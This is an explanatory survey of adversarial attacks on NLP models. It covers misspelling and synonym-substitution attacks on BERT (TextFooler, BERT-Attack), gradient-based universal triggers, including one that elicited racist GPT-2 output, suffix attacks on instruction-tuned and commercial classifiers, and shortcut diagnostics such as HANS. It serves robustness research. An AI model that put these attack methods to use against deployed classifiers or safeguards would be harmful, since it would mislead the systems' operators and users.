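A single edit lowered BERT's accuracy by 44.5 points, compared with 20.6 points (from 79.2% to 58.6%) for a recurrent network that takes only whole words as input. The whole-word network converts every unfamiliar string to the same "unknown" token, so most misspellings of "beautiful" become the same input and the attacker has few distinct inputs to try. BERT's fragments preserve most of the word's letters, but almost every misspelling produces a different series of tokens, and one of those series may happen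 to produce the wrong answer.

Pruthi and colleagues propose placing a separate word recogniser in front of the classifier as a defence. This small recurrent network receives each word as its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters between, and uses the neighbouring words to predict the intended word. Swapping two internal letters doesn't change this input, so BERT with this defence scored 88.3% with or without swaps. Against all four kinds of edit it scored 75.0%, while adversarial training on misspelled reviews reached only 47.0%.

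A less accurate word recogniser protected BERT better. For words outside its vocabulary, one version used a second recogniser trained on more text, while another substituted the word "a". Using the second recogniser produced fewer word errors (6.9% against 10.6%), but BERT was more accurate under attack with the "a" substitution (75.0% against 73.0%). Substituting "a" gave the attacker fewer distinct inputs to choose from.

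The recogniser restored about two thirds of the lost accuracy by correcting the words before BERT processed them. Much of the failure therefore came from how BERT converts misspelled words into embeddings. The classifier had learned what "beautiful" implies about a film, but only for the token that represents the correct spelling.

### How TextFooler chooses its replacements

Synonym swaps avoid this problem because every replacement is a real word. The best-known attack of this kind is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* It is a black-box attack that needs the probabilities a classifier assigns to its labels.

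TextFooler first ranks the words by how much the prediction depends on them. Let F_Y(X) be the probability that the model gives to the correct label Y for text X, and let X∖w be the text without the word w. If the prediction stays the same after the deletion, the importance of w is

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

If the deletion changes the prediction to another label Z, the increase in Z's probability counts as well:

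I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)]

The attack skips function words such as "the" and works through the rest from the most important down. For each one it does the following:

1. It collects up to 50 of the nearest words in a space of word vectors designed to put synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. Each must have a cosine similarity above 0.7 to the original word. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way.)
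2. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech.
3. It inserts each remaining candidate into the text and compares sentence vectors from a separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder. It discards the candidate if the similarity is below a threshold.
4. If any surviving candidate changes the prediction, it uses the one that keeps the sentence most similar and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that most reduces the probability of the correct label and goes on to the next word.

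The search is greedy, meaning that it never goes back to reconsider an earlier replacement.

Take the positive review "The cast gives a superb performance". The scores and candidate words in this example are invented.

| Word deleted | Probability of "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | |
| superb | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| performance | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| cast | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| gives | 0.95 | 0.01 |

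Deleting "superb" changes the prediction to negative, so its importance is 0.55 + 0.55. Suppose the nearest words are "excellent", "splendid" and "superbly". The part-of-speech filter removes "superbly". "Excellent" leaves the probability of "positive" at 0.95, and "splendid" lowers it to 0.83. Neither changes the prediction, so TextFooler keeps "splendid" and moves on to "performance". "Efficiency" fails the sentence check, "show" lowers the probability to 0.64, and "execution" lowers it to 0.38, which makes the prediction negative. The result is "The cast gives a splendid execution". Both replacements passed every filter, but "execution" is a synonym for a different sense of "performance".

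Jin and colleagues ran the attack on 1,000 test examples from each dataset. IMDB and MR contain film reviews, Yelp contains reviews of businesses, and AG News contains news items sorted by topic. SNLI contains pairs of sentences, labeled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

| Dataset | Average length (words) | BERT's accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed |
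|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| Yelp | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% |
| MR | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| AG News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% |
| SNLI | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% |

For IMDB this is about 13 words per review, and for MR about three words per sentence.

The ranking step makes the attack much more effective. When the researchers replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy was 68.3% on MR instead of 11.5%, and 80.8% on AG News instead of 12.5%. This suggests that BERT can tolerate doubtful synonyms in most positions, but that many of its predictions depend heavily on a few words that an attacker can find.

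### Using BERT to attack BERT

Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, kept the same two stages but changed how each works. To rank the words, they replaced each one with a blank marker, instead of deleting it, and measured how far the correct label's logit fell in the fine-tuned classifier under attack. A second BERT, trained only to fill in blanks, supplied the replacement words.

The attack leaves the original word visible when the model predicts replacements. If it blanked out "cat" in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. With "cat" left in place, the model's predictions tend to be closer in meaning. A single run of the model also provides candidates for every position. For sentiment tasks, the attack uses a dictionary to remove antonyms, because "good" and "bad" often fit the same position.

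BERT-Attack reduced accuracy on IMDB to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words, and on Yelp to 5.1% by changing 4.1%. It needed an average of 454 queries per IMDB review, compared with TextFooler's 1,134. A replacement word may fit the context but change the meaning, as in one published example where the attack turned "i highly recommend it" into "i inordinately recommend it".

Both sources of "synonyms" are noisy. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) lists the candidates each method proposes for the word "On". The word vectors suggest "Circa", "Dated" and the Spanish "Sobre", while BERT with the word left visible suggests "pending", "the" and "ahead". TextFooler would skip "On" because it is a function word, but the lists show how many bad candidates the later filters have to remove.

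### Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

These results show a weakness in BERT only if the original labels are still correct for the altered texts. The evidence on this looks contradictory, partly because researchers measured different things. An altered review can keep its sentiment but lose its exact meaning, or keep both and still read oddly.

Jin and colleagues asked two people to judge 100 altered sentences from MR and 100 from SNLI. People's labels for the original and altered versions agreed 92% of the time on MR and 85% on SNLI. On a scale where 1 means similar to the original and 0 means dissimilar, the altered sentences scored 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI. The MR sentences came from an attack on a recurrent network, so only the SNLI figures concern attacks on BERT.

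In Li and colleagues' own test, people classified 91% of original IMDB reviews correctly and 85% of altered ones. On MNLI, a harder dataset of the same kind as SNLI, they classified 90% of original examples correctly and 70% of altered ones. This 20-point drop means that many of BERT's "errors" on MNLI were not clearly errors.

Earlier studies had asked raters whether the original and altered texts were similar. Morris and colleagues objected that two long texts that differ by a few words are similar even if those words reverse the meaning. They instead asked raters whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28, close to "not sure". One example changed the description of a film from a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

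A grammar checker also found more errors in the altered version than in the original for 50% of TextFooler examples. The figure was 38% when examples from an older attack on a recurrent network were included.

The harshest verdict comes from Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They conclude that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks by four methods, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack, do not preserve meaning. Nobody judged whole texts to get this figure. For each attack, crowdworkers used a seven-point scale to rate 100 single replacements shown alone and another 100 shown with a few words of context. The researchers accepted a replacement if its average rating was at least 5, "somewhat agree", and then estimated the share of valid attacks as

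P(valid) ≈ Σ p(i) qⁱ

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that changed i words and q is the share of single replacements that passed. For TextFooler, q was about 0.24 in context. An attack that changed one word would then have a 24% chance of being valid, one that changed two words about 6%, and one that changed three words about 1.4%. Averaged over all lengths, the estimate was about 4%.

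The formula counts a text as invalid if any of its replacements is poor, even one that matters little to the label. It also assumes that good and bad replacements are spread randomly across texts. If the good ones cluster in certain texts, the true share of valid attacks is higher than the formula gives. Hauser and colleagues expect the true share to be lower, because readers are less likely to accept a text with several changes, even if each change would be acceptable alone.

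*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), a larger study, helps reconcile these results. It surveyed 378 people about reviews that nine attacks had altered to fool a smaller version of BERT. Readers gave the correct sentiment for 88.8% of original reviews and 85.9% of those altered by TextFooler, not a statistically significant difference. They were right for 71.1% of BERT-Attack's reviews and 55.4%, little better than guessing, of those from BAE and CLARE, two other attacks that also take their replacements from a blank-filling model.

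TextFooler therefore often changes what a review says but seldom changes whether it is favourable, so most of the errors it causes in a sentiment classifier are genuine. This argument is weaker for BERT-Attack, and weaker still for tasks such as MNLI, where a small change in meaning can change the correct answer.

Running the altered text through a second classifier gives a rough check on whether the swaps changed its meaning. If they had reversed the sentiment of a review, the second model should detect the new sentiment. Li and colleagues gave BERT-Large the IMDB reviews altered to fool the smaller BERT, and it still classified 86% of them correctly by their original labels. On MNLI it got only 43% right. That lower figure could partly reflect weaknesses the two models share, but it could also reflect swaps that changed the correct label.

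### How success falls under stricter rules

The other way to settle the dispute is to forbid doubtful replacements and count the attacks that still succeed. Morris and colleagues raised TextFooler's thresholds to 0.9 for word similarity and 0.98 for sentence similarity, the levels at which people agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. They also rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error.

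Hauser and colleagues found that TextFooler's code was more lenient than its published description. The code set the word similarity threshold at 0.5 instead of the published 0.7. Its sentence check compared each new version with the previous one instead of the original, so small changes could add up to a large one. In one test, they kept the code's thresholds and corrected only the comparison.

In *Distinguishing Non-natural from Natural Adversarial Samples for More Robust Pre-trained Language Model*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) trained a detector to recognise artificially altered text. They counted an attack as successful only if the detector rated the altered text as more likely natural than not.

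| Condition added to TextFooler | Dataset | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence check against the original text | AG News | 85.0% | 25.0% |
| Sentence check against the original text | Yelp | 90.5% | 49.2% |
| Detector accepts the text as natural | MR | 80.5% | 35.2% |
| Detector accepts the text as natural | IMDB | 86.6% | 40.4% |
| Strict thresholds and grammar check | MR | 86.6% | 10.6% |
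| Strict thresholds and grammar check | IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Strict thresholds and grammar check | Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |

The same detector cut BERT-Attack's success rate on MR from 84.7% to 13.9%, and that of DeepWordBug, which uses misspellings, from 82.2% to 8.5%. We can learn little about meaning from the result for misspellings, because typos are easy for a detector to spot even though readers understand most of them.

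Of the strict conditions, word similarity lowered the attack's success rate the most. When Morris and colleagues dropped that condition alone, success on IMDB rose from 13.9% to 87.1%, while dropping only the grammar check raised it to 15.0%. TextFooler's high success rate had depended largely on substituting words that were not close synonyms.

The strict figures probably understate the number of valid attacks. Hauser and colleagues point out that their raters accepted some replacements well below the 0.9 threshold, which excludes them. The search also misses some attacks, since a slower genetic search under the same strict conditions on MR succeeded on 12.0% of examples instead of 10.6%. Some of the remaining attacks are hard to dispute. For example, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" changed BERT's prediction.

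Hauser and colleagues also made attacks succeed less often by changing the model. They fine-tuned BERT on texts in which they had replaced important words with loosely similar ones. For each text to be classified, they then made eight copies, randomly replaced 40% of the words other than function words in each, and added up the logits. TextFooler's success rate fell to 3.9% on AG News and 4.4% on Yelp, while accuracy on unaltered texts dropped by less than one point. TextFooler had built its examples without access to the random-replacement step, so an attacker who could query the complete system might do better.

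### A benchmark of attacks checked by people

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built the AdvGLUE benchmark by applying 14 attack methods to five tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests. An automatically altered example had to fool three models, two based on RoBERTa and one on BERT. Word-level attacks could change no more than 15% of the words. Five people then labelled each remaining example, which was kept only if at least four of them agreed and their answer matched the original label.

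About 90% of the examples failed somewhere in this process. The paper's abstract attributes these failures to changed meaning or misled annotators, but in the paper's own breakdown, automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples before anyone saw them. Of the examples that people judged, 30% to 40% failed because the annotators disagreed and another 20% to 30% because the label had changed. The failure rate in human review was therefore 50% to 70%, which is a serious problem for the original attacks but much less than 90%.

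BERT-Large averaged 33.7% on AdvGLUE, compared with 85.8% on the ordinary tests. DeBERTa-Large, a later and stronger encoder, scored 60.9% on AdvGLUE and 92.7% on the ordinary tests. On the part of the benchmark built with TextFooler, BERT scored 42.0% and DeBERTa 65.1%. These results show that classifiers fail on some valid examples and that separately trained models share these failures. The gap between BERT and DeBERTa also suggests that better pretraining removes much of the weakness. The scores don't measure how often a classifier fails on reworded text, because Wang, Xu and colleagues selected examples that had already fooled several similar models.

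### Word-level edits against large language models

Later systems have been harder to fool with edits to single words. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) attacked fact-checking systems that search for evidence about a claim and then judge it true or false. TextFooler and similar word-level and character-level attacks succeeded at most 3.9% of the time against the systems built around large language models.

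The comparison is indirect. TextFooler needs probabilities, but the fact-checkers return only a verdict, so the researchers had to build the edits on stand-in models, with no guarantee that they would transfer. Edits tuned to one classifier often fail on another, as happened with BERT-Large on IMDB. The 3.9% therefore measures how well old attacks transfer, and a search run directly against a language model might find more edits that work.

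Rewriting the whole claim worked much better, succeeding on 20% to 40% of claims. One language model proposed new versions, and another revised the first model's instructions after each failure, with at most ten attempts per claim. Each rewrite had to pass checks that it was coherent, resembled the original and made the same core assertion. The result depends on those checks being stricter than TextFooler's.

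Synonym swaps found by search may have lost most of their effect on current systems, but the underlying instability remains. Large models are still oversensitive to simple edits that nobody has optimised, such as the new names and number formats that Han and colleagues put into mathematics problems.

### How much of the claim survives

Most of TextFooler's and BERT-Attack's examples change the meaning of the text to some degree, so they do not support the claim that BERT loses almost all its accuracy on texts with the same meaning. Correcting one faulty comparison alone removed between about half and two thirds of TextFooler's successes. Even under strict rules, though, a search can find a replacement that people would normally accept but that makes BERT misclassify the text, for roughly one text in twenty to one in seven. The share is considerably higher if the only requirement is that a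 review keep its positive or negative sentiment.

The evidence also suggests that these classifiers contain the relevant knowledge but that their use of it depends on wording. Hauser and colleagues applied their random-replacement step to a BERT fine-tuned without the special training. Even with 40% of the eligible words replaced in each of the eight copies, the combined prediction was correct for 87.9% of news items and 94.5% of Yelp reviews. A model that recognised a topic or sentiment only from exact words could not be this accurate. BERT's prediction for any single wording can still depend on a few words, which TextFooler's ranking identifies.

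The experiments with TextFooler and BERT-Attack recorded only the classifiers' outputs, so they don't show where in the network the failure occurs. The substitute word's representation might move steadily away from the original word's through the layers, or it might stay close until the last step, where a small difference is enough to change the predicted label.

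## Universal triggers: one phrase that misleads a model on almost any input

A universal trigger is a fixed sequence of tokens that an attacker finds once and then adds to any input, whereas TextFooler and BERT-Attack start a new search for every text. Because the same words cause errors on many different texts, a trigger is evidence about how the model behaves across inputs, not just on one sentence. The standard search for triggers uses gradients, adapted to work on whole tokens.

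### Estimating the effect of a token swap

An attacker who has the model's weights could try every possible replacement for a token, but with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, this would take 30,000 runs of the model for each position. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) instead estimates the effect of every replacement with one run and one gradient computation.

Let L(e) be the model's loss (its error on the correct label) as a function of the embedding e of one token, with the rest of the text fixed. For a small change d, L(e + d) is approximately L(e) + d·∇L(e), where ∇L(e) is the gradient at e. Replacing the token with another whose embedding is e′ means that d = e′ − e, so

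L(e′) − L(e) ≈ (e′ − e)·∇L(e)

The gradient is the same for every candidate, so the attacker computes it only once. Scoring each token in the vocabulary then takes one dot product, and the attacker picks the token with the largest result.

Suppose each embedding has two entries, u and v, and the loss is L(u, v) = 4u + v − u². The current token's embedding is (1, 1), where the loss is 4. The gradient is (4 − 2u, 1), which equals (2, 1) there.

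| Candidate | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1.5) | +2.5 | +1.5 |
| B | (4, 2) | +7 | −2 |
| C | (0, 2) | −1 | −2 |

The estimate favours B, but swapping in B would make the model more accurate. The gradient gives the slope only at the current embedding, while this loss rises until u = 2 and then falls, and B lies well past the peak. Real token swaps are also jumps, because the attacker cannot move an embedding by an arbitrarily small amount. The estimate also leaves out interactions between swaps, so two swaps that each raise the loss may cancel out when combined.

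Ebrahimi and colleagues reduced the second problem by recomputing the gradient after each swap and keeping the ten most promising series of swaps. Their main target was a news classifier with convolutional and recurrent layers that took single characters as input. By changing at most 10% of the characters, they made it choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the texts. Swapping whole words was much harder when the replacements had to be near-synonyms, and they fooled a convolutional sentiment classifier on only 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly.

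In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) apply the same kind of search to models that rank search results or score other models' answers.

### From one text to many

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, avoided the need for synonyms by adding words instead of replacing them. They looked for a trigger t that minimises the average loss for a chosen wrong label ỹ over many texts x:

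min over t of the average of L(ỹ, f(t; x))

Here f(t; x) is the model's output when the trigger precedes the text. Since the attacker now wants a low loss on the wrong label, the best replacement is the one with the lowest dot product. To turn positive reviews negative, the search runs as follows:

1. Put "the the the" in front of every review in a batch of positive reviews.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for "negative" at each trigger position and average it over the batch.
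3. For one position, use the averaged gradient to list the 20 most promising tokens.
4. Run the model with each of these tokens and keep the one that gives the lowest actual loss on the batch.
5. Go on to the next position, and repeat with new batches until the trigger stops improving.

Step 4 guards against the error in the example above, because a candidate like B would fail when the model ran on it. The averaging in step 2 makes the trigger universal. If a swap helps the attack on one review and hinders it on another, the two effects partly cancel, so the search favours tokens that shift the model's predictions the same way on most reviews. Wallace and colleagues built their triggers on one part of each dataset and tested them on another.

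### Accuracy before and after

The search for sentiment triggers excluded words that express sentiment, since adding "amazing" to a negative review would prove little. The attack on entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, each with a premise and a hypothesis. The trigger was a single word placed before the hypothesis.

| Correct label | Target model | Type of network | Trigger | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
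|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Word-level classifier | Recurrent | "zoning tapping fiennes" | 86.2% | 29.1% |
| Negative | Word-level classifier | Recurrent | "comedy comedy blutarsky" | 86.6% | 23.6% |
| Entailment | ESIM | Recurrent | "nobody" | 89.5% | 0.03% |
| Entailment | Decomposable Attention | Attention without recurrence, but not a transformer | "nobody" | 89.5% | 0.15% |
| Entailment | Decomposable Attention with ELMo | Recurrent embeddings | "nobody" | 90.9% | 0.5% |

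The search used gradients from the first two entailment models but not the third, so the last row also measures transfer. Triggers aimed at contradictions were much weaker, lowering ESIM's accuracy by eight points on average.

For question answering, Wallace and colleagues put a wrong answer of their choice, such as "new york", inside a sequence of other tokens at the start of every SQuAD paragraph. They built each trigger for one type of question. Their main target was BiDAF, a recurrent system. Of the question-answering systems they tested, QANet is the closest to a transformer because it combines convolutions with self-attention. They reported only how often the output exactly matched the planted answer, not how often the systems still answered correctly.

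| Question type | BiDAF: correct before the attack | BiDAF: planted answer, no other trigger words | BiDAF: planted answer, full trigger | QANet: planted answer, full trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 32.3% | 0.6% | 31.6% | 14.2% |
| Who | 72.5% | 13.8% | 48.3% | 21.9% |
| When | 80.6% | 28.6% | 44.0% | 20.8% |
| Where | 60.0% | 16.9% | 46.7% | 9.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 72% of "why" questions. The researchers got that result on a version of BiDAF with ELMo embeddings, after querying the model to find which trigger words to remove.

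The only transformer among the targets was GPT-2, a text-generating model. A nonsensical six-token prefix produced explicitly racist text in 63 of 100 samples from the smallest version and 58 of 100 from a model three times as large. There was no test without a prefix, but the prefix's one racial term, used alone, produced explicitly racist text in only 2% of samples. The counts for the smaller model are not fully reliable, because the four categories reported for its 100 samples add up to 110.

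Later work confirmed that transformer classifiers are vulnerable too. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) tested DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. A five-token trigger lowered its accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%, and another lowered its accuracy on negative reviews from 92.4% to 10%.

### Triggers as a report on the dataset

"Nobody" makes a model reject almost every entailment partly because of how SNLI was made. Crowdworkers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis that followed from it, one that might be true and one that could not be true. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that the workers took shortcuts, often contradicting a premise by adding a negation or writing that the people in it were sleeping. A simple classifier given only the hypothesis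 chose the right label 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label.

They measured how strongly each word was associated with each label by pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The result is zero if the word and label occur together exactly as often as they would by chance. Imagine 3,000 hypotheses, with 1,000 for each label. "Nobody" occurs in 30 of them, of which 27 are contradictions, two are neutral and one is an entailment. With natural logarithms, its PMI with contradiction is

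log [ 0.009 / (0.01 × 0.333) ] = log 2.7 ≈ 0.99

Its PMI with entailment is log 0.1, or about −2.3.

Rare words distort this measure. A word that occurs only once, in a contradiction, has a PMI of log 3 ≈ 1.10 and would rank above "nobody". Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count. In the example, this lowers the PMI to about 0.14 for "nobody" and about 0.01 for the one-off word, so "nobody" now ranks higher.

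In the SNLI data, "nobody" has the highest PMI with contradiction of any word. Wallace and colleagues found that all ten of the trigger words they listed for contradiction ranked in the top 3% by this measure. They also showed that an attacker could skip the gradient search and simply use high-PMI words. Adding "no", "tv" or "naked" to entailed hypotheses lowered the Decomposable Attention model's accuracy to 2.3%, 1.5% and 3.8% respectively.

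The trigger "tv" did slightly more damage than "no", though no one would read it as a negation. This also counters the objection that "nobody" in front of a hypothesis could pass for a clumsy negation, which would make "contradiction" a defensible answer.

On this evidence, a trigger for an entailment model reveals a real artefact in the dataset. The artefact also explains why the attack transferred so well between the three models, which had all learned from the same hypotheses. Triggers pushing towards entailment may have failed because the main artefact for that label is word overlap between premise and hypothesis, which a fixed word cannot create. The next section examines that shortcut.

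The dataset artefact explains which word works as a trigger, but not why that one word outweighs everything else in the input. Gururangan and colleagues found that ESIM correctly answered 71.3% of the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong, so it must have been using the premises. Yet with "nobody" in front of the hypothesis, it recognised almost no entailments, because it weighed that word so heavily that the premise no longer mattered.

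### Triggers as a fault in combining tokens

The dataset explanation fits the question-answering triggers less well. Some of their words are natural cues, such as "because", which has the highest PMI of any word near the answers to "why" questions. Others, such as "how" in the trigger for "who" questions, never occur near the right kind of answer. Wallace and colleagues built 20 triggers for each question type from words with high PMI. The best were usually only slightly more effective than the planted answer alone, and the best one for "why" questions never worked on BiDAF.

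The triggers' success also depends on the order of their words, not only on which words they contain. Shuffling the words that surround the planted answer reduced the success of the "why" trigger from 31.6% to 1.7% on average, but the success of the "where" trigger fell only from 42.9% to 34.8%.

The researchers also cut each question down to its first word ("When was the battle?" became "When?"), and the triggers for "who", "when" and "where" then succeeded every time. This suggests that BiDAF looks for a phrase of the right type in a suitable context, and that the rest of the question only sometimes helps it find a better candidate. Jia and Liang exploited the same overstability with sentences about the wrong quarterback.

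Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, searched for triggers on pretrained language models using only plain, unlabelled text. The triggers severely reduced the accuracy of prompt-based classifiers later built from those models, which classify a text by predicting a word. The search had no access to the classifiers' training labels, so artefacts in those labels cannot be the cause. Classifiers made by conventional fine-tuning were not vulnerable to the same triggers, which suggests that fine-tuning changed how the models used the affected representations.

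The two explanations therefore apply to different degrees in different tasks. Word counts alone can be enough to find a trigger for entailment, but triggers for question answering and pretrained models depend more on how the model combines tokens, and nobody has traced them to a simple count.

### Do triggers transfer to instruction-tuned models?

The models in the original experiments were each trained on one task from one dataset, whereas current systems learn to follow instructions across many. Results suggest that triggers meant to override refusals do not transfer reliably between these newer models. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) found inconsistent transfer among 13 open models. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that reusing a suffix on new requests worked about half the time on Mistral-7B but less than 1% of the time on Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B.

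In *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025) attacked three small transformers that did ordinary classification by choosing a label in response to a prompt. For each position in the suffix, their method keeps a probability for every token and gives the model the average of the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. It adjusts the probabilities gradually, which avoids HotFlip's long jumps, and picks actual tokens only at the end. One resulting suffix was "dash OleDb dangling haste".

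Soor and colleagues trained this four-token suffix on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, using five tasks at once. It lowered Qwen's accuracy by 6 to 28 points. A trigger built with the 2019 method under the same conditions lowered it by at most 3 points, so the near-total failures on SNLI do not carry over to this setting.

Much of the suffix's apparent transfer to other models may come from models that could barely do the task switching from one default answer to another. Accuracy for the second model, Phi-1.5, fell from 73% to about 28% on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, and from 57% to about 43% on an entailment test. Each pair of figures adds up to about 100%, and suffixes of six and ten tokens gave the same results. This would happen if Phi gave one label to nearly every example before the attack and the opposite label afterwards. TinyLlama, the third model, had the same two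 scores as Phi before the attack, which also fits a fixed answer.

Soor and colleagues conclude that worked examples in the prompt weaken the attack. Their results support this for Phi on three of the five tasks. On every task, however, the four-token suffix harmed Qwen's performance more with four worked examples than with none.

### Universal suffixes against a commercial classifier

Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) give stronger evidence of transfer between tasks in *FlipJev*. They attacked Jev, a commercial language model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The developer supplies the question, such as "Is this news text about sports?", and the attacker can only add to the text being judged.

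Liu and colleagues had no access to gradients, so they mutated short suffixes at random and kept those that most raised the probability of "no" across ten documents. The suffixes could not contain words related to the subject of the question. They built one suffix for each of nine datasets and tested it on documents for which Jev had correctly and confidently answered "yes". The suffixes changed 114 of 264 answers (43%), while a neutral note changed none. Ordinary injected commands such as "Please output no" also failed.

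By far the most effective of the nine suffixes was found using scientific papers and a question about computer science. It changed 90% to 100% of answers on five other datasets, each with a different question. Across all 72 combinations of suffix and new dataset, an average of 18% of answers changed.

Most of the suffixes resemble a garbled question, such as "is 'no' accurate for category of question below". Liu and colleagues altered the suffixes to find out why they work. The original suffixes changed 46% of answers in a repeat test. Deleting the word "question" reduced this to 4%, and shuffling the tokens reduced it to zero. The researchers conclude that the suffixes act as fixed surface patterns rather than as instructions.

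These tests exaggerate how much the suffix depends on its exact words. The search stopped once the average probability of "no" passed 50%, and every unnecessary word was then deleted. On new documents the average was between 36% and 55%, so weakening the suffix even slightly would restore many correct answers. An altered suffix could therefore keep much of its effect on the probabilities and still count as a complete failure.

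The same suffixes affected two forms of the question differently. Five of the suffixes contained the full pattern, which asks whether a negative answer "is accurate". They changed 80 of 150 answers when Jev judged whether a statement was true. When the developer's question instead asked Jev to choose between named options, Jev answered correctly for all 150 of the same attacked documents. A separate search found suffixes that worked against the choice format, but they had little effect on the true-or-false format on two of the three datasets tested.

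Jev could therefore still get the right answer from the attacked text, but the suffix interfered with how it used that text for one form of question. Finding where the interference occurred would require access to the model's representations, which its developer, TypeSafe, does not provide.

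## Word-overlap shortcuts: is grammatical knowledge missing or unused?

The premise "The judge and the actor slept" entails the hypothesis "The actor slept", but "The doctor saw the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer saw the doctor". In both pairs, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, so a classifier must use grammar to tell them apart. If it answered "entailment" whenever the words overlapped, it would get the first pair right for a bad reason and the second pair wrong.

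### Three shortcut rules

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS to find out whether classifiers rely on word-overlap shortcuts. A program generated its 30,000 sentence pairs from thirty templates. Each pair targets one of three shortcut rules, which give the correct label for only half of the pairs. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, a large crowdsourced entailment dataset, and then tested it on HANS.

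| Rule: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis | Pair that breaks the rule | BERT on pairs that follow the rule | BERT on pairs that break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the premise (lexical overlap) | "The doctor was paid by the actor." "The doctor paid the actor." | 95% | 16% |
| is an unbroken string of words from the premise (subsequence) | "The doctor near the actor danced." "The actor danced." | 99% | 4% |
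| is a complete grammatical unit of the premise (constituent) | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." "The artist slept." | 98% | 16% |

BERT scored 84% on MNLI's test set. On HANS it behaved much like a program that always answers "entailment", which would score 100% on the pairs that follow a rule and 0% on the rest. Random guessing would score 50% on both, because the researchers merged MNLI's other two labels, "neutral" and "contradiction", into "non-entailment". BERT scored 0% on pairs that only swap subject and object. Three older classifiers, none transformers, scored between 1% and 11% on the pairs that break a rule.

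HANS is a fixed diagnostic set, whereas TextFooler and the trigger searches look for inputs that fool a particular model. Every model is tested on the same HANS sentences, so scores are comparable, and a low score can't result from searching thousands of variants for one that causes an error. BERT's failure on HANS is a case of overstability.

People found HANS harder than MNLI but did not fail in the same way as the models did. Crowdworkers averaged 76% accuracy, and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowdworkers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so their mistakes probably did not come from the shortcut rules. Some of the sentences are also known to mislead human readers.

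Training on MNLI does little to discourage the lexical overlap shortcut. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that support it and 261 that contradict it, so the shortcut is right 89% of the time when it applies. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle those by learning a second shortcut about negation, without learning any grammar.

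### A near-human score built on cue words

A model can score highly on a dataset's own test questions by relying entirely on such cues. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, studied a task in which a model gets a claim and a reason and must choose which of two statements connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct choice is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

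The larger BERT model reached 77% in its best run, close to the 80% average for untrained people. When Niven and Kao removed the claim and the reason, leaving only the two statements to choose between, BERT's best run still reached 71%. Across the dataset, "not" appeared in just one of the two statements in 64% of questions, and that statement was correct 61% of the time. In the test portion, it was correct only 52% of the time, so "not" alone cannot explain BERT's score. Other common words, such as "is" and "are", also predicted the correct answer to some extent.

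Niven and Kao then balanced out all such cues by adding a copy of each question with the claim negated, which makes the other statement correct. Each statement is now right once and wrong once, so a method that ignores the claim must score 50%. BERT's best run on the balanced test scored 53%, and its average was 50%.

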